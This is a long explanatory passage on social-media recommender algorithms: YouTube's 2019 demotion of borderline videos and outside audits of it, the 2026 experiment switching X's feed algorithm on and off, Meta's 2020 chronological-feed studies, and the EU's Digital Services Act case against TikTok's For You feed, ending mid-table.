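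Watch time includes hours that people later regret, so YouTube began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five, and a model predicts the ratings of people who don't answer. But someone who believes the Earth is flat may give a flat-earth video five stars. YouTube needed a separate rule to reduce such recommendations because neither watch time nor satisfaction would stop the system from making them.

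### What changed in January 2019

YouTube announced the rule on 25 January, a day after BuzzFeed published an investigation into its "Up Next" recommendations (Kelleher, 2019, *Up Next*). The rule covered "borderline" videos and harmful misinformation, such as fake miracle cures and false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. YouTube said these videos made up less than 1% of its content. They stayed on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

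Up to nine outside evaluators judge each video in a sample, using public guidelines. They consider whether the video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and doctors advise on medical claims. Classifiers trained on these judgements score videos that nobody has reviewed. The recommender then demotes any video classified as borderline. YouTube made more than 30 changes of this kind in 2019, starting in the United States, and by March 2021 had extended the policy to every country where it operated.

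Reducing borderline recommendations may have done little harm to YouTube's business. The company says that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. Demoting borderline nudity had similarly raised engagement in Facebook's test. YouTube also says that many borderline videos can't carry advertising. If accurate, these statements would explain why YouTube's change didn't meet the resistance that Facebook's did.

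### What the 70% counts

A footnote to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* gives the figure's exact scope. The figure covers US watch time on borderline videos that people reached through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. It compares the average for 17 September to 14 October 2019 with January of that year. In June, YouTube had claimed a fall of over 50%. YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* describes this as a fall in watch time, but another copy of the post, Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), describes it as a fall in the number of views.

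The 70% drop was only in viewing that came from these recommendations, so total viewing of borderline videos must have fallen by less, unless viewing by other routes fell at least as much. For example, if Americans had watched 100 hours of borderline videos, 40 of them through these recommendations, a 70% cut would reduce the 40 hours to 12 and the total to 72. This assumes that nobody replaced the lost hours by searching for the videos or following links from other sites. YouTube said in 2021 that borderline videos got most of their views from sources other than these recommendations.

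YouTube also decided which videos were borderline. If it used the same classifiers to demote videos and to measure the result, any borderline video the classifiers missed was neither demoted nor counted.

### A daily count from outside

In *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked the claim with their own classifier. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their software recorded the first 20 recommendations that followed the latest video from each of about 1,100 news and information channels. They kept the 1,000 most recommended videos each day, which gave them more than eight million recommendations. The classifier used each video's title, description, transcript and comments. A human agreed with 78% of its conspiratorial labels, and it identified 86% of the videos that a human considered conspiratorial.

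Conspiracy videos fell from almost 10% of recommendations at their peak in late 2018 to 3% at their lowest, around the beginning of June 2019. This was a drop of about 70%, measured in recommendations rather than watch time. When Faddoul and colleagues gave more weight to recommendations shown beside popular videos, the share reached its low in May 2019 and then rose steadily. By the end of the study, it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the policy.

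YouTube made its announcement shortly after a boom in conspiracy videos, so part of the fall may have come from the boom ending.

The reduction was also uneven. Ten channels that had supplied over 20% of the conspiratorial recommendations before April 2019 later supplied less than 0.5%. Five others rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. They included Fox News and the Science Channel, and most of the five mixed ordinary videos with conspiratorial ones. Faddoul and colleagues suspected that YouTube was treating them as trusted sources. YouTube now rarely recommended flat-earth and miracle-cure videos, which it had named in its announcement, but it continued to recommend videos about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in the American government.

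The researchers could not tell why the share had rebounded. Creators might have learned to evade the classifiers, or YouTube might have automated work previously done by people or relaxed its criteria. Their software also browsed without an account, so their data excluded the personalised recommendations that regular viewers of conspiracy videos get.

### Who watches extremist channels

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube, and which recommendations they were shown, between July and December 2020. They used lists of "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Neither category is the same as YouTube's "borderline". Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for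 more than a fifth of the time spent on alternative channels.

Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched any from an extremist channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist channels, and the corresponding figure for alternative channels was 93%. About half the views came from links outside YouTube.

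To test for rabbit holes, Chen and colleagues counted how often people followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel when they weren't subscribed to any channel of that type. These visits made up 0.01% of all video visits, but 3% of participants made at least one. YouTube has more than 250 million American users, and 3% of them would be at least 7.5 million people.

These findings suggest that the 2019 policy did little for the people who watched extreme videos most, because it exempted recommendations to subscribers. When participants were watching an alternative channel, 48% of the recommendations beside the video led to another alternative channel. Personalisation also affected election videos. In a study of 361 users in November and December 2020, Bisbee, Brown and colleagues found that users who were more sceptical of the American election result were more likely to be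 recommended videos about its legitimacy.

Volunteers for the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on internet policy, gave a more alarming account. Between July 2020 and May 2021 they reported 3,362 videos they regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* found that 71% of the reports concerned recommended videos, and concluded that "the algorithm is the problem". But YouTube has said that recommendations account for about 70% of watch time, so about 70% of the reports would concern recommended videos even if those videos were no more likely to be regretted than others. The 71% figure alone is therefore not evidence against the algorithm.

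### Bots that copy real people

A viewing log records what someone watched, but not what they would have watched if they had left every choice to the recommender. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built test accounts to estimate the difference. They used the viewing histories of 125 people from a large American panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four bots logged in and watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four.

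After that, one bot went on to watch the next 60 videos the person had really watched. The second always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored the partisanship of each video by its channel, and attributed the difference between the copying bot and a recommendation-following bot to the user's own preference:

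preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

On average, all three recommendation-following bots watched videos that were less partisan than those the person watched. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The gap did not shrink as the bots continued, so following recommendations for longer didn't lead to more extreme videos. Another experiment with viewers of far-left channels gave similar results.

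An ordinary audit could reach the opposite conclusion from the same recommendations. Suppose a far-right viewer's videos average 0.20 on a scale where 0 is neutral, and a bot that follows the recommendations ends up at 0.10. An auditor comparing the bot with a neutral feed would report a bias of 0.10 to the right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues would report that the recommender moderated the viewer's experience by 0.10. Both numbers are correct, but only the second is measured against what the viewer chose to watch.

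However, the person had been using YouTube in the ordinary way and had probably clicked on some of its recommendations. Years of earlier recommendations might also have shaped their tastes by 2021. The subtraction counts all of this as preference, so it can show that the recommender wasn't pushing people further at the time of the experiment, but it can't rule out that the recommender had done so earlier.

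The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from computers, not phones.

### Two explanations for the same result

The studies made after 2019 could mean either that YouTube fixed a serious problem or that the problem had never been large. In Chen's data, alternative channels received 3% of all views and extremist channels 0.5%, close to estimates from 2019. An earlier study of viewing from 2016 to 2019 also found a small, dedicated audience. If the recommender had been driving much of that viewing, one would expect a larger drop. But these studies used different samples and channel lists, so they could have missed a moderate change.

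Chen and colleagues raise another possibility, that the susceptible people had already been radicalised before 2019. Their participants' attitudes are consistent with this but don't prove it. Predicted viewing of alternative channels in 2020 was 383 minutes a week for people with the highest hostile sexism scores in a 2018 survey, and less than half a minute for those with the lowest. The survey can't show whether YouTube had helped to form those attitudes. If it had, changing the recommendations in 2019 would have protected newcomers without helping people who had already subscribed.

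The pandemic and an election also altered what people looked for during the same period, and in 2020 YouTube relied more heavily on automated removal of videos. Researchers would have to run the old recommender beside the new one to isolate the effect of the 2019 policy, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, the old one is impossible to recreate. YouTube could have measured the effect by keeping a holdout group without the demotions and publishing the comparison, as Twitter did.

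### The amplification paradox

Test accounts that click on whatever YouTube recommends have often ended up with more extreme videos, but logs of real viewers show that few people reach such videos through recommendations. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) attributes this difference to viewers' preferences. Extreme videos are niche, and most people don't choose them even when a recommender offers them.

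Suppose a page offers 20 videos, three of them extreme. A test account that picks at random will choose an extreme one 15% of the time. A person who gets ten times as much value from an ordinary video as from an extreme one, and chooses in proportion to value, will pick an extreme one in 3 out of 173 cases, or less than 2% of the time. The recommender learns from that person's choice and offers fewer extreme videos on the next page, but the test account's random clicks don't lead to this reduction.

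Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated site with 600 users and 600 videos, divided into five political categories. The recommender suggested videos that similar users had watched. Far-right videos made up 12.5% of the catalogue. When a new user started with one far-right video and then clicked at random, the far-right share of recommendations rose modestly, from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users followed their own tastes, they watched fewer extreme videos on average than they would have by choosing from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

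The researchers used only one set of parameters and describe the model as something like an existence proof. It shows that a simple recommender can produce both findings, but not that YouTube's does. The users' tastes and politics also stay fixed whatever they watch, so the model can't test whether repeated exposure makes people want more extreme videos, which is the fear behind the phrase "rabbit hole".

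The paradox also affects how to interpret combined audit results. In *8%*, Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023) combined 151 audits of YouTube, TikTok, Google Search and other services, and estimated that 8% to 10% of recommendations were potentially harmful, while about a quarter actively protected users from harm. Both estimates describe what the systems offered, and would match what people watch only if people chose at random. AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) points out that auditors also cannot repeat such tests exactly, because past activity affects what a system recommends next.

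Viewers of Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, may behave more like the blind test accounts. They swipe to start the next Short instead of choosing among 20 thumbnails. They can swipe past a video immediately, but only after the app has shown it. Chen's 2020 logs and Hosseinmardi's experiments of early 2023 concern the sidebar and homepage, so their reassuring results may not apply to Shorts.

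### Correcting one's own feed

YouTube also gives people buttons for rejecting recommendations. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* tested them with 22,722 volunteers, whose browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to video thumbnails. According to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, a news article about the study, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for comparison, none. The researchers analysed more than half a billion recommendations that followed, between December 2021 and June 2022. Engadget reported the effect of each kind of feedback.

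| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Someone who would otherwise have seen 100 more videos of the kind they rejected would still see 88 after pressing "Dislike". People who install an extension to report regrettable videos are probably unusually annoyed with YouTube, so the percentages may differ for other users. But the comparison group also consisted of such people, so their annoyance doesn't explain the weak effect. infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022) quotes YouTube's objection that the study "doesn't take into account how our systems actually work".

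A button also helps only people who know about it. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American users and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Those who knew of it rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. The study also used test accounts to watch videos on a topic and then try to remove the resulting recommendations. Neither the watching nor the attempts at removal had much effect on the recommendations beside a video, which suggests that these depend mostly on the video that is playing.

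Watching different videos can work better. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi's team had bots copy 44 far-right viewing histories and then switch to the history of a centrist. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar looked like that of someone who had always watched centrist videos, whether the bot had first watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

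So YouTube's recommender does let people leave a political bubble, at least on a computer. But the bots never went back to watch another far-right video, as a person trying to change their habits might. Clearing an account's entire watch history worked faster. When the researchers did this to prepare an account for another experiment, the first recommendations showed no trace of the earlier viewing. A real user who did the same would also lose useful recommendations.

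### What a user could still be shown

These experiments tried a few ways of changing a feed. Curmei (2024), in *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems*, asks what the best possible way would achieve. She borrows the idea of reachability from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and other systems. The reachability of a video is the highest probability of being shown it that a user could achieve by changing what they do:

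ρ(u, i) = maxₐ P(i | u, a)

u is the user, i is the video, and a is any set of actions the user can take, such as rating five videos differently. P is the probability that the system recommends the video after those actions.

A recommender can make a video unreachable without anyone intending it. Suppose the system places three videos on a political scale at −1, 0.5 and 1. It gives each user a number p based on their behaviour, multiplies p by each video's position, and shows the video with the highest result. If p is 0.4, the scores are −0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so the user sees the third video. If p is −0.4, the user sees the first. The moderate video at 0.5 never has the highest score, except in a three-way tie when p is zero. The system won't recommend it even to a user who wants it, whatever they watch, like or dislike. If the system instead picked a video at random 3% of the time, the moderate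 one would have a 1% chance of appearing.

A low ρ indicates that the system's design keeps a video from someone, whatever they do. If ρ is high and the person never sees the video, their own behaviour is a better explanation. The measure doesn't require a theory of how people behave, but without one it can't predict whether anyone will take the steps needed to reach the video. Its basic form also covers only one round of feedback, so it would miss a video that takes 30 changed choices to reach.

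YouTube could calculate reachability from its own model, but outsiders can only try different behaviour with test accounts. If any account is recommended the video, the video is reachable, but if none is, some untried sequence of clicks might still have worked.

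## The experiment that switched X's algorithm on and off

Hosseinmardi's bots could not show how far YouTube's earlier recommendations had shaped the people they copied. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for such lasting effects in an experiment on real users. They found that people who turned the algorithm on became more conservative in some of their political opinions, while people who turned it off did not become less conservative. They concluded that the algorithm's influence persists. If so, a platform can't undo it just by going back to a chronological feed. But the two findings come from different groups of people, so they are not enough on their own to support that conclusion.

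### Four groups of users

In 2023, X offered everyone two tabs. "For you", the default, showed posts the algorithm had chosen and ordered, including some from accounts the user didn't follow. "Following" showed posts in chronological order. Because users could switch between the tabs, the researchers could run the experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to use only one.

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 people completed a first survey, and 4,965 of them completed a second one about seven weeks later. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds with equal probability, regardless of which they had used before. Participants received $2.50 for keeping to that feed and returning for the second survey.

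Of the people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed. Of those who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one and 1,918 stayed. Gauthier and colleagues compared each group that switched with the group that started on the same feed and stayed, in effect running two experiments at once.

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some installed a browser extension that recorded their setting, and 89% of these were on their assigned feed. The main analysis compares people by the feed they were assigned, including those who didn't keep to it, because dropping them would have spoiled the random assignment. Estimates for those who complied were very similar.

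### What changed in seven weeks

The second survey asked about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities match those of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
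| Negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The table's first row is an average score for how much people prioritized issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm on raised this score by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised the share who called the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 points and the share with a negative view of Zelensky by 7.4 points (the table's figures are rounded). All three estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the Zelensky estimate, for instance, runs from 1.8 to 13 points.

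Testing many questions separately increases the risk of a chance finding, so the researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. This is a small effect, which would put the average person who switched at about the 55th percentile of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, with Democrats hardly moving, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

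Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The index moved 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, a shift indistinguishable from zero. The switch-off groups were about three times as large as the others, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. The published figures imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal anywhere near 0.12.

Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people identified with, or affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Party loyalty may take longer than seven weeks to change. The first survey included questions about party identification and feelings towards the parties, but only the second included questions about priorities, Trump and Ukraine. The study therefore measured the shift in those views by comparing randomly formed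 groups, not by tracking changes in each person's answers.

### Whom people followed

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts from each of the two feeds for participants who installed it. The researchers used a language model to label the posts and checked a selection by hand. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. The share of posts from news organisations fell from 27% in the chronological feed to 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1% and liberal posts from 32% to 33%. Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, probably because 46% of the sample were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans.

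Huszár and colleagues had found a similar tilt to the right in 2020, before Musk bought the company. Such a tilt can arise without a political motive. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggested that the algorithm promoted whatever drew the most engagement, which happened to be more conservative in America in 2023 (Science Media Centre Spain, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026). In another country, the same algorithm might push people to the left.

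Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It shows someone a post by an activist they have never heard of, and they follow the activist. The activist's posts then also appear under "Following" and keep appearing if the person turns the algorithm off.

A few new accounts can greatly change a chronological feed, because the accounts that post most take up the most space. If someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, then adds five activists who each post 20 times a day, the five activists will supply half the feed.

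To test this, the researchers collected the follow lists of 2,387 participants after the second survey. Only 556 had started on the chronological feed, and 270 of those had switched the algorithm on. Those 270 followed more conservative accounts than the people who had stayed on the chronological feed (by 0.17 standard deviations), and in particular more conservative activists (0.18, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.32). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. Among people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no significant difference to the kinds of account they followed.

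The extension measured more directly how these follows changed people's feeds. At the end of the study, conservative accounts wrote about 24% of the posts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on, compared with about 15% for people who had kept it off. This is a difference of 9 percentage points, or 60%. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

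The 60% figure comes from a small sample. Only 599 people across all four groups ran the extension at the end. If they were divided like the full sample, about 70 had switched the algorithm on and about 75 had stayed on the chronological feed. The interval around the 9 points runs from 2.6 to 15.5. The people who had switched the algorithm on had been told to use the algorithmic feed until the end, so the extension recorded what they would have seen in the chronological feed. This is good evidence that turning off the algorithm would leave many of the new posts in place, but it doesn't show how turning it off would affect people's opinions.

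### From asymmetry to persistence

Nobody in the experiment was assigned to switch the algorithm on and then off again. The argument that its effects on opinion persist joins results from two different sets of people:

1. X's algorithm makes people more conservative on some issues.
2. It had already done this to the people who were using it when the study began.
3. When some of those people stopped using it for seven weeks, their opinions did not change back.
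4. The effect therefore lasts for at least seven weeks without the algorithm.

Random assignment supports two claims, each limited to one group. Switching the algorithm on changed the opinions of people who had previously chosen the chronological feed, and switching it off changed nothing for people who had been using it. The experiment can't show that the algorithm had changed the second group's opinions earlier, because no one measured those opinions before the group first used it.

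The table gives some indirect support for that missing step. On all three questions, seven weeks with the algorithm brought chronological users close to the level of people who had been using it all along, which would make sense if the algorithm had moved both groups to about the same level. But the similar averages could also be a coincidence, since the groups differed in other ways. People who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college degree (63% against 56%) and were more likely to use X for serious news.

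Gauthier and colleagues checked whether such differences could explain the asymmetry. They reweighted each set of people to match the other's background, and the results held. They also used people's backgrounds to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed, and found that people with a high predicted chance did not react differently from the rest. These checks make age, education and the other recorded characteristics unlikely explanations. As the researchers acknowledge, the checks can't rule out traits that no survey question covered, such as autonomy and a desire for control.

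Suppose people who choose the chronological feed read political posts closely, and people who leave X on its default setting skim them. The close readers change their minds when the algorithm brings them new posts, but the skimmers don't react when those posts disappear. The experiment would then find an effect from switching the algorithm on and none from switching it off, even if every close reader would have gone back to their old opinions within a week of turning it off again.

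Novelty could produce the same pattern. Suddenly seeing posts from unfamiliar activists might sway people for two months and then stop having an effect. Long-standing users would already be past that stage, so switching the algorithm off would have no effect to reverse. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over a longer period.

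Calling the switch an "initial" exposure, as Gauthier and colleagues do, is also problematic. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so many of the people who had chosen the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before. If its effects last, these people should already have been affected, and seven more weeks should have added less. Their earlier exposure may have been short, or the older algorithm may have had a weaker effect. Even so, the fact that they shifted at all counts slightly against the idea of strong persistence.

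The case is stronger for follow lists than for opinions, since a follow lasts until the user cancels it. People who had turned the algorithm off followed much the same kinds of account as people who had kept it on. But the researchers collected the lists only once, so they couldn't tell which accounts any particular person had picked up from the algorithm and later kept.

Most summaries leave out this distinction. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed". The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) states that continued following "explains" the asymmetry, but the researchers wrote only that it helps explain it. A later academic paper, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating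 exposure from engagement* (2026), repeats the claim that users kept following the new accounts after switching to the chronological feed. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, was more careful, calling it a "persistence hypothesis". The hypothesis is plausible, and the changes to people's chronological feeds make it more so, but it remains untested.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

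Gauthier and colleagues also use their hypothesis to explain an earlier and much better-known result, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). Around the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones, while a randomly chosen comparison group kept the normal ranking. The researchers recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds and asked them to complete five surveys (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

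People with the new feeds spent much less time on both platforms, and spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. People saw less from sources that shared their politics and from sources on the other side, because posts from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences took up more of the feed.

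Yet after three months the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Turnout did not change either.

Everyone in this comparison began with a ranked feed, so the researchers tested only what happens when a platform switches ranking off. They would have found no change if the algorithm had never influenced anyone's politics, which is how many people read the result, but also if it had influenced people years earlier and the influence had lasted. Switching ranking off on X didn't change attitudes either, so Gauthier and colleagues would also have had a null result if they hadn't included people who switched it on.

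Two experiments they cite, in which people left a platform altogether, give their explanation some support. Americans who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, and deactivation before the 2020 election seemed to reduce support for Trump, though that result missed the researchers' own threshold for significance. Deactivation removes the accounts a person follows as well as the ranking, but it also removes their friends' posts, groups and an hour or so of daily distraction, any of which might matter more.

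Guess and colleagues had simpler explanations. Three months may be too short to change political attitudes. The participants' friends also still had ranked feeds and shared what they found there, so the algorithm still affected what participants saw. Twitter's algorithm affected its holdout group in the same way.

### Sixty-three emergency changes

The Facebook experiment also had a problem with its comparison group, because Meta was changing the ranking while the experiment ran, from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary emergency ("break-glass") measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. The people with ranked feeds were therefore using an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm for part of the experiment. Guess and colleagues had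 not mentioned the measures.

Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the emergency measures from a separate set of Meta's data on views of news links. From election day, 3 November, until early March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year around the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi's team concluded that the measures might account for a considerable part of that gap.

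A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency measures may have widened the gap between the two feeds. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59, a gap of 41%. If the measures cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout, it would have been 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22%. If they worked only from 3 November, a little before the halfway point, the gap without them would have been about 32%. On either assumption, the ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

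The calculation relies on two definitions that don't match. Guess and colleagues counted posts by anyone with two or more reports of misinformation, whereas Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets with poor ratings for accuracy. Outsiders also can't say exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did, because Meta has not published this information. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge these difficulties and add that a surge of election misinformation at the time may have affected their estimate.

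In their original article, Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This was a fair general caution, but readers would not have guessed from it that the system had changed during the experiment. *Science*, which had published the study, printed the criticism in September 2024 with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). According to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors wanted to attach a more prominent caveat to the study's conclusions.

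The criticism most weakens the finding that Facebook's ranking protects people from misinformation, because that finding depends on which ranking was running. It weakens the null result on attitudes less, because people in the two groups did see very different feeds for three months and their attitudes stayed much the same. But if the emergency measures also made the ranked feed less divisive, the usual feed might have affected attitudes in a way that this comparison missed.

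Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm in the summer of 2023 without telling anyone. Because they worked independently of the company, it could not influence the study's design, but they also had no way to find out about such changes.

### Reordering X from the browser

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) avoided some of this uncertainty by changing the ranking itself. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, they gave X users a browser extension that identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes and moved them up or down within the algorithmic feed. According to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*, users' feelings towards the opposing party changed within days by an amount that would previously have taken at least three years.

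This bears on the gap in Gauthier's argument because it shows that at least some people respond when the contents of an algorithmic feed change. Users of that feed can't all be like the skimmers in the example above. However, the change Piccardi and colleagues found was in affective polarisation, which had not changed in either direction when Gauthier's participants switched feeds.

The two results are compatible. Turning X's algorithm on or off changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment, news and activism in the feed. The extension changed only the position of the most hostile political posts. If its effect lasts for months, a company that wants to reduce hostility would do better to demote hostile posts than to abandon ranking. On Facebook, abandoning ranking also increased the amount of misinformation in the feed. Facebook's staff had proposed similarly narrow fixes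 to the 2018 formula.

A browser extension also lets researchers experiment without the platform's cooperation. Tucker and Allen, in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, note that experiments on a platform's features generally need that cooperation, which researchers rarely get, and that later changes to the platform may invalidate the findings. Researchers can use an extension again whenever the platform changes, but it works only in a browser, so it can't reorder what people see in the phone app.

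### Switching on, then off

A direct test of persistence would start with people who use the chronological feed and randomly divide them into three groups. The first would stay on that feed for 14 weeks, the second would use the algorithm for 14 weeks, and the third would use the algorithm for seven weeks and then return to the chronological feed for another seven. Everyone would answer the same political questions at the start, after seven weeks and at the end.

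The effect would have worn off if people who had returned to the chronological feed ended up with the same opinions as those who had never left it, and persisted if they still resembled the people using the algorithm. Personality could not explain the difference, because people would have been assigned to the groups at random. A further survey six months later would show whether a lasting effect was slowly fading.

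A fourth group could test the proposed mechanism. Its members would also switch the algorithm on and then off, but when they switched it off they would unfollow every account they had added in the first seven weeks. If their opinions went back and the third group's did not, the follow list would be the cause. A platform that changed its ranking could then offer users a remedy by listing the accounts they had found through the old ranking and asking which they wanted to keep.

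The main obstacle is the number of people needed. Gauthier's experiment had about 600 people in each of the groups that started on the chronological feed, just about enough to detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. If half of the effect wore off, detecting the remaining 0.06 equally reliably would take four times as many people, or about 2,400 in each group. Four groups would need about 9,600. Since only about a quarter of users were on the chronological feed, researchers would have to find about 40,000 X users willing to take part. Some would also drop out at each switch. In the 2023 experiment, 22.7% of people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't.

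Researchers have since used AI agents to audit X. Agents cost less than human participants and could show how following new accounts changes a feed, but not how long a person's opinions last. X could easily recruit 40,000 people. Twitter's former holdout group would have been even better suited to such a test, because its members had not chosen the chronological feed themselves. The company could have tested persistence by switching the algorithm on for a random part of that group and later off again, without differences between people who choose different feeds affecting the results. X has since changed its ranking model, so the same test today would measure the effects of a different algorithm.

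## TikTok's For You feed under European law

X users can turn the algorithm off by choosing another tab, and European law gives TikTok users a similar choice. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on the duties of online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't personalised. Only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it, according to a European Commission official quoted in Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”*. Nearly everyone gets the personalised For You feed, which the Commission is trying to change.

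In November 2026, the Commission accused TikTok of letting its For You feed draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials told reporters that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before and that, to their knowledge, nobody elsewhere in the world had either (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

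### What the law requires

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires the companies that run them to assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to users' mental health and to minors. They must consider how the design of their recommenders affects those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

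A company can therefore break the law even if nobody proves that its feed made a particular person ill. The Commission has to show that the company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, which is easier than proving that an algorithm changed people's opinions, as researchers studying X tried to do. But safeguards must be "effective", and judging whether they are still involves part of the causal problem, because it means estimating what people would have seen without them.

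A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the Commission makes before it reaches a decision. The company can then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the company offers changes and the Commission accepts them, the changes become legally binding commitments and the case can end without a fine.

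Otherwise the Commission may issue a non-compliance decision and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The amount depends on the nature, seriousness, recurrence and duration of the breach, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, does not publish its revenue, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, cites a report that it hoped to take in $186 billion in 2025. That would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. Past fines have been much lower, and DSA proceedings have no fixed deadlines, as Stroebele Romero (2026) notes in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*.

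### Five accusations and no fine

The Commission has dealt with different parts of TikTok's service separately.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
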